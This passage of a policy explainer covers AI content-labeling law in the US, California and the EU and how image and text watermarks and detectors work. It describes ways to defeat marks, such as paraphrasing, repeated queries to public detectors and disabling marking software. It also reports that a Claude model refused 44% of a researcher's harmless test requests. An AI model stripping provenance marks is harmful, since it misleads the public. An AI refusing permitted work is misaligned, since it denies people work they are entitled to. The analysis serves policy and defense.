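For each violation, the Attorney General could seek up to $2,500 per act of circumvention, product or service, or a single sum of up to $25,000. A removal service that processed 10,000 clips could in principle owe $25 million. Courts could triple the damages for a repeat violation within three years and reduce them for people who had no reason to know they were breaking the law. State attorneys general could also sue, as could AI companies and platforms harmed by a violation. A person depicted in a fake could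 not sue under these provisions.

The research exemption is valuable because nobody can tell how robust a mark is without trying to break it. It covers work to test or improve disclosures and detection tools. But it does not define "researcher", so a journalist who tests detectors might want legal advice. It also leaves unclear whether researchers may publish the software they use in a test.

### Models that people run themselves

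Most of these rules assume that content carries a mark, but the output of an open-weight model may not. NIST explains that watermarking usually depends on separate software that runs during or after generation, and anyone with the source code can switch it off. Some developers train the model itself to produce marks, but limited further training may undo that.

The person running the model then has no label to remove and no account that could be suspended. They might violate the 2026 bill by distributing unlabeled content for money, but investigators would first have to find them and prove, without a watermark, that AI made the content. It would also be unclear whether the content lacked a "required disclosure" if nobody involved counted as a provider.

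The bill covers systems that reach users through interstate or foreign commerce, but the FTC would struggle to collect a penalty from a foreign company with no American office or assets. Many foreign providers must label content under other laws. China requires conspicuous labels on AI content that may mislead the public, and the European Union requires machine-readable marks. Those rules may help with mainstream products, but people can still run a downloaded model without its marking software.

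From January 2027, California will bar sites that host AI models from knowingly offering one that fails to place durable disclosures in its output, according to Young and colleagues. Schatz's bill has no such provision. Adding one would make marked output the default for casual users, but it would not stop anyone from disabling the marks after downloading the model or getting the model elsewhere.

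Under California's SB 1000, a provider that knows an identifiable licensee has made a system noncompliant must end the license or notify the licensee within 72 hours. A notified licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. But the provider has no duty to monitor licensees, and the procedure is of little use against an anonymous person with a copy of the model on a laptop.

### Public detectors

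A watermark helps the public only if people can detect it, which is why Schatz's 2026 bill includes a detection duty. EBU Spotlight reports that Google already lets the public check for its SynthID watermark through the Gemini assistant, Chrome and Google Search.

A public detector also helps attackers, who can alter a clip, test it, and try again until the detector finds nothing. NIST considers detectors without limits on use particularly vulnerable to this. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards before companies open their detectors to the public, such as using several watermarks or unique keys. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting the number of checks per second.

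The 2026 bill does not say whether companies may impose such limits. The California Legislature originally allowed reasonable limits to protect the security of a company's AI system. SB 1000, in the text published by CalMatters (2026), also allows reasonable limits to prevent malicious use of the detector. It renames the detector a "disclosure verification tool", which better describes software that reads marks, and lets companies rely on a qualifying tool made by someone else.

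California's experience suggests that a legal duty alone does not produce working detectors. The original law applied to companies with more than a million monthly users, and TechInformed puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation per day. On August 12, ten days after the law took effect, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS published a test of thirteen companies. They found dedicated public detectors for only six. One of those correctly identified every image from its own company's generator, and Indicator says it fooled the other five detectors.

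Ten days is a short time, and a company without its own detector may still attach Content Credentials that an independent tool can read. But the legislature passed the law in 2024, so companies had plenty of warning. SB 1000 has since removed the million-user threshold, extending the duty to many smaller developers with fewer engineers to build a detector. Schatz's bill also has no size threshold for AI companies, so shared tools would be very important. NIST warns that if each developer uses its own watermark and detector, a person checking one suspicious clip may have to try every detector.

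The FTC could ease both problems by approving shared detectors that give platforms fast access, limit repeated checks by the public, and return a plain answer instead of a score, which attackers could use to improve their edits. Journalists and investigators could apply for fuller access, as Young and colleagues propose for forensic work.

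## Labeling AI-generated text

Text is much harder to label than pictures or sound. Suppose the person who made the city hall clip also asks a chatbot for a 150-word news report about the fire. When they paste the report into a post, any metadata stays behind in the original file, and if the report opens with "Written by AI", they can delete that line. Only a mark hidden in the wording is copied along with the text, and there is little room to hide one. Software can slightly change millions of pixels in a picture without anyone noticing, but the report has only 150 words, and readers will notice an odd word.

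### From a lasting notice to a chatbot notice

The 2023 bill required a lasting visible notice on AI-generated text, which was close to impossible because a notice written in words can be deleted like any other text. The U.S. Senate text of the bill required metadata for images, video and audio but not for writing, so the visible notice was the only label it required for text. A watermark could not have replaced the notice, because readers cannot see one.

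*Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content*, the 2026 announcement from the Office of Senator John Curtis, gives no reason for dropping this duty and leaving text to the working group. The sponsors' description of the bill has hardly changed since 2023. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill targets labels and disclosures on AI products* quotes a promise from that year to tell people whether "what they're reading, seeing or hearing" comes from AI, and in 2026 Schatz still spoke of content that people "see and read online".

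The bill would do little about the "synthetic books and articles" that Mary Rasenberger, chief executive of the Authors Guild, warned of when she endorsed it. An audiobook in a lifelike AI voice or a realistic AI photograph on a book's cover might need a label, but the writing itself would not.

The chatbot notice is the only remaining label for text. Most people who open ChatGPT already know what it is, so the notice matters more in a customer-service window or on an automated social media account. The U.S. Senate draft of the 2026 bill counts a conversational system that publicly posts text as a chatbot, so a bot that argues with strangers online would apparently have to identify itself. A person who pastes a chatbot's answer under their own name would not have to disclose anything, so readers of the city hall report would see no notice.

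### A watermark made of word choices

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to hide a mark in the choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random. The watermark changes the procedure as follows:

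1. Software runs the previous token through a hash function to get a number.
2. That number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same previous token always produces the same lists.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus, δ (delta), to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities, and the process starts again.

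The result reads like ordinary prose. But anyone who knows the hash function and the generator can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. A person who writes without knowing the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts, while the marked model uses them more often. The detector measures the excess with this formula:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

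Here T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green ones, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Chance alone would produce about γT green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation around γT, so z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds γT.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5) and the detector flags a text when z is above 4. The 150-word report has about 200 tokens. An unmarked text of that length would average about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. The table gives invented but plausible counts for the report and three other texts.

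| Text | Tokens (T) | Green tokens (g) | Share green | z | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 200 | 140 | 70% | 5.7 | Yes |
| Report after paraphrase | 200 | 115 | 57.5% | 2.1 | No |
| Short message | 30 | 21 | 70% | 2.2 | No |
| Long article after paraphrase | 800 | 460 | 57.5% | 4.2 | Yes |

The short message has the same share of green tokens as the original report, but 21 green tokens out of 30 could easily occur by chance. Length helps detection so much that the detector can still flag an 800-token article after a paraphrase that hides the watermark in a 200-token one.

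Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the false positive rate at about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts for a threshold of 4. Raising the threshold to 6 would cut this to about one in a billion, but the detector would then miss even the original report. Repetition can also cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name will collect too many green tokens, so the researchers suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

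The detector caught 98.4% of 200-token passages from a small model in a test with δ set to 2. Most of the passages it missed were predictable, often text the model had memorized from human writers.

### Predictable answers and paraphrase

Predictable text is hard to watermark because the bonus has little effect when one token is almost certain. With δ at 2, the bonus multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If a green token and a red token are equally likely, the green token's chance rises from 50% to 88%. But if a red token starts at 99.9%, its chance falls only to about 99.3%, even if every alternative is green. A stricter version of the watermark bans red tokens, which marks the text more strongly but can force the model to write something wrong.

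Dates, names, quotations and much computer code therefore carry very little of the mark. This is a problem for a labeling law because a bare news report is more likely to mislead people than a short story of the same length, but probably allows fewer free choices of wording.

Changing a few words does not remove the mark from a long text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that if someone who knows the lists changes 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way possible, the score under the strict version is still about 6.3. But a paraphrasing tool can replace far more than a fifth of the words, and its user doesn't have to know anything about the lists.

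Figures that NIST collected in 2024 fit this pattern. Repeated paraphrasing of texts of about 225 words cut detection to 20%, while ordinary paraphrasing reduced it only slightly in texts longer than about 400 words. These figures probably overstate how well detection works today, since current chatbots can rewrite a passage more thoroughly than older paraphrasing tools. The argument that strong watermarks are impossible concerns a patient attacker, but defeating the watermark in a short text can take little patience.

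### SynthID-Text in everyday use

Ordinary products now include text watermarking. Google DeepMind published a method called SynthID-Text in 2024, and Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company uses a version of it in its Claude models. The method runs a tournament among candidates for the next word, and a secret key and the preceding few words determine the winner. "Overcast" might win after one phrase and "grey" after another, so the model does not favor either word overall. If the same few preceding words appear again, the software does not watermark the next word.

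Google tested whether watermarking harms text quality by serving marked text to some Gemini users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for unmarked text. According to Anthropic, there was no statistically significant difference, and people who compared answers side by side saw none either. This is good evidence that watermarking doesn't harm everyday writing, but such ratings could miss a small loss on harder tasks. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) cites earlier studies in which text watermarks made models worse at some tasks and at following instructions.

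If Anthropic's key detects a mark in a text, Claude was probably involved in writing it. The key can't show whether a person or another company's AI wrote an unmarked text, and it can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words to detect, but a translation carries the mark throughout because Claude chooses every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office could add an AI signature to its own release by having Claude translate it. If an immigrant wrote a letter to her landlord in her first language and had Claude translate it, the letter would also carry the mark, and a visible label reading "AI-generated" would be unfair to her.

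Outsiders also struggle to check whether a company marks its text. In September 2026, Desyatirikov tried to find Claude's watermark without the key by asking the model to choose among four words after varied strings of digits. An established test of this kind had worked on models that researchers marked themselves, but it found nothing in ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned test found a pattern in Fable that was absent from two Claude models then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, at rates that varied between digit strings, and an unmarked model from another developer showed a shift just as large. Desyatirikov therefore called the result inconclusive. A regulator enforcing a text-marking duty would probably need access to each company's key or detector.

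Few people have that access today. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says Anthropic's text detector is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, news organizations, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organizations. The company also warns that some older models may not mark text reliably when developers change how randomly the models pick words.

### Detectors that judge style

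People without a key often turn to software that guesses from style whether AI wrote a text, such as the commercial detector Pangram. According to Anthropic, such products look for habits of phrasing, including AI models' frequent use of the word "quietly". They don't need help from AI companies, so they might detect unmarked text from an open-weight model. But people have these habits too, and a user can ask a chatbot to avoid them.

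The false positive rate of a red/green watermark can be calculated, because the lists are random and a human writer doesn't know them. The maker of a style detector has to measure errors on sample texts instead, and the results may not hold for a newer model or for writers unlike those in the sample.

Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. In a batch of 1,000 essays, 20 of them written by AI, a detector that catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones would flag about 18 AI essays and 10 human ones. More than a third of the accused students would be innocent. If AI wrote 200 of the essays, only about 4% of the accused would be. The school can't tell which case applies because it doesn't know how many essays AI wrote. A student who kept no drafts may have little to offer in defense, so a style score alone is a poor basis for punishment or a mandatory label.

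### Europe's rules for text

The European Union has already legislated on the problem that the 2026 bill leaves for study. Article 50 of its AI Act requires AI providers to ensure that output, including text, is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", as summarized in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as technically feasible, a qualifier much like the one in the 2023 bill. Systems are exempt if they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input.

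| Duty | 2023 bill | 2026 bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot identifies itself | No separate duty, but its text needs a notice | Yes | Yes, unless it is obvious |
| Visible notice on AI text | Yes, lasting if feasible | No | Only on some published text |
| Hidden mark in AI text | No | No | Yes |

The European duty to show a visible notice covers only text that somebody publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. It does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it, or if the person using the AI is acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. A news site that published the city hall report without review would have to disclose the AI's role, but a private individual who posted it as a prank might not.

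A voluntary code of practice, final since June 2026, adds the technical detail. The European Commission has accepted it as a way to demonstrate compliance, and about 190 organizations had signed by the end of July. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (Freshfields, 2026) explains that the code generally expects two layers of marking, but only one for free-form text, which can't carry metadata. Providers must watermark such text when it is longer than 200 tokens. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, defended that threshold by arguing that marking harms quality only in very short texts. Two hundred tokens is roughly 150 words, about the length of the city hall report. Most comments, product reviews and scam messages are shorter.

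The law firm PLMJ reports that the code treats watermark detection in free-form text as one of the less reliable methods and also lets only specialists use it. Schatz's bill, by contrast, requires that any user be able to check images, video and audio. If Congress later extended the bill to text, it would have to decide whether to give ordinary users a tool that could lead them to wrongly accuse someone.

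The marking duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and since December 2 to systems that were already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared detector or a common way to send queries, so that a fact-checker doesn't have to try each company's tool separately.

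These rules already affect Americans. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the marking to Europe. As a result, an American who asks a current Claude model for a long news report will usually get a watermarked one, though no federal law requires it.
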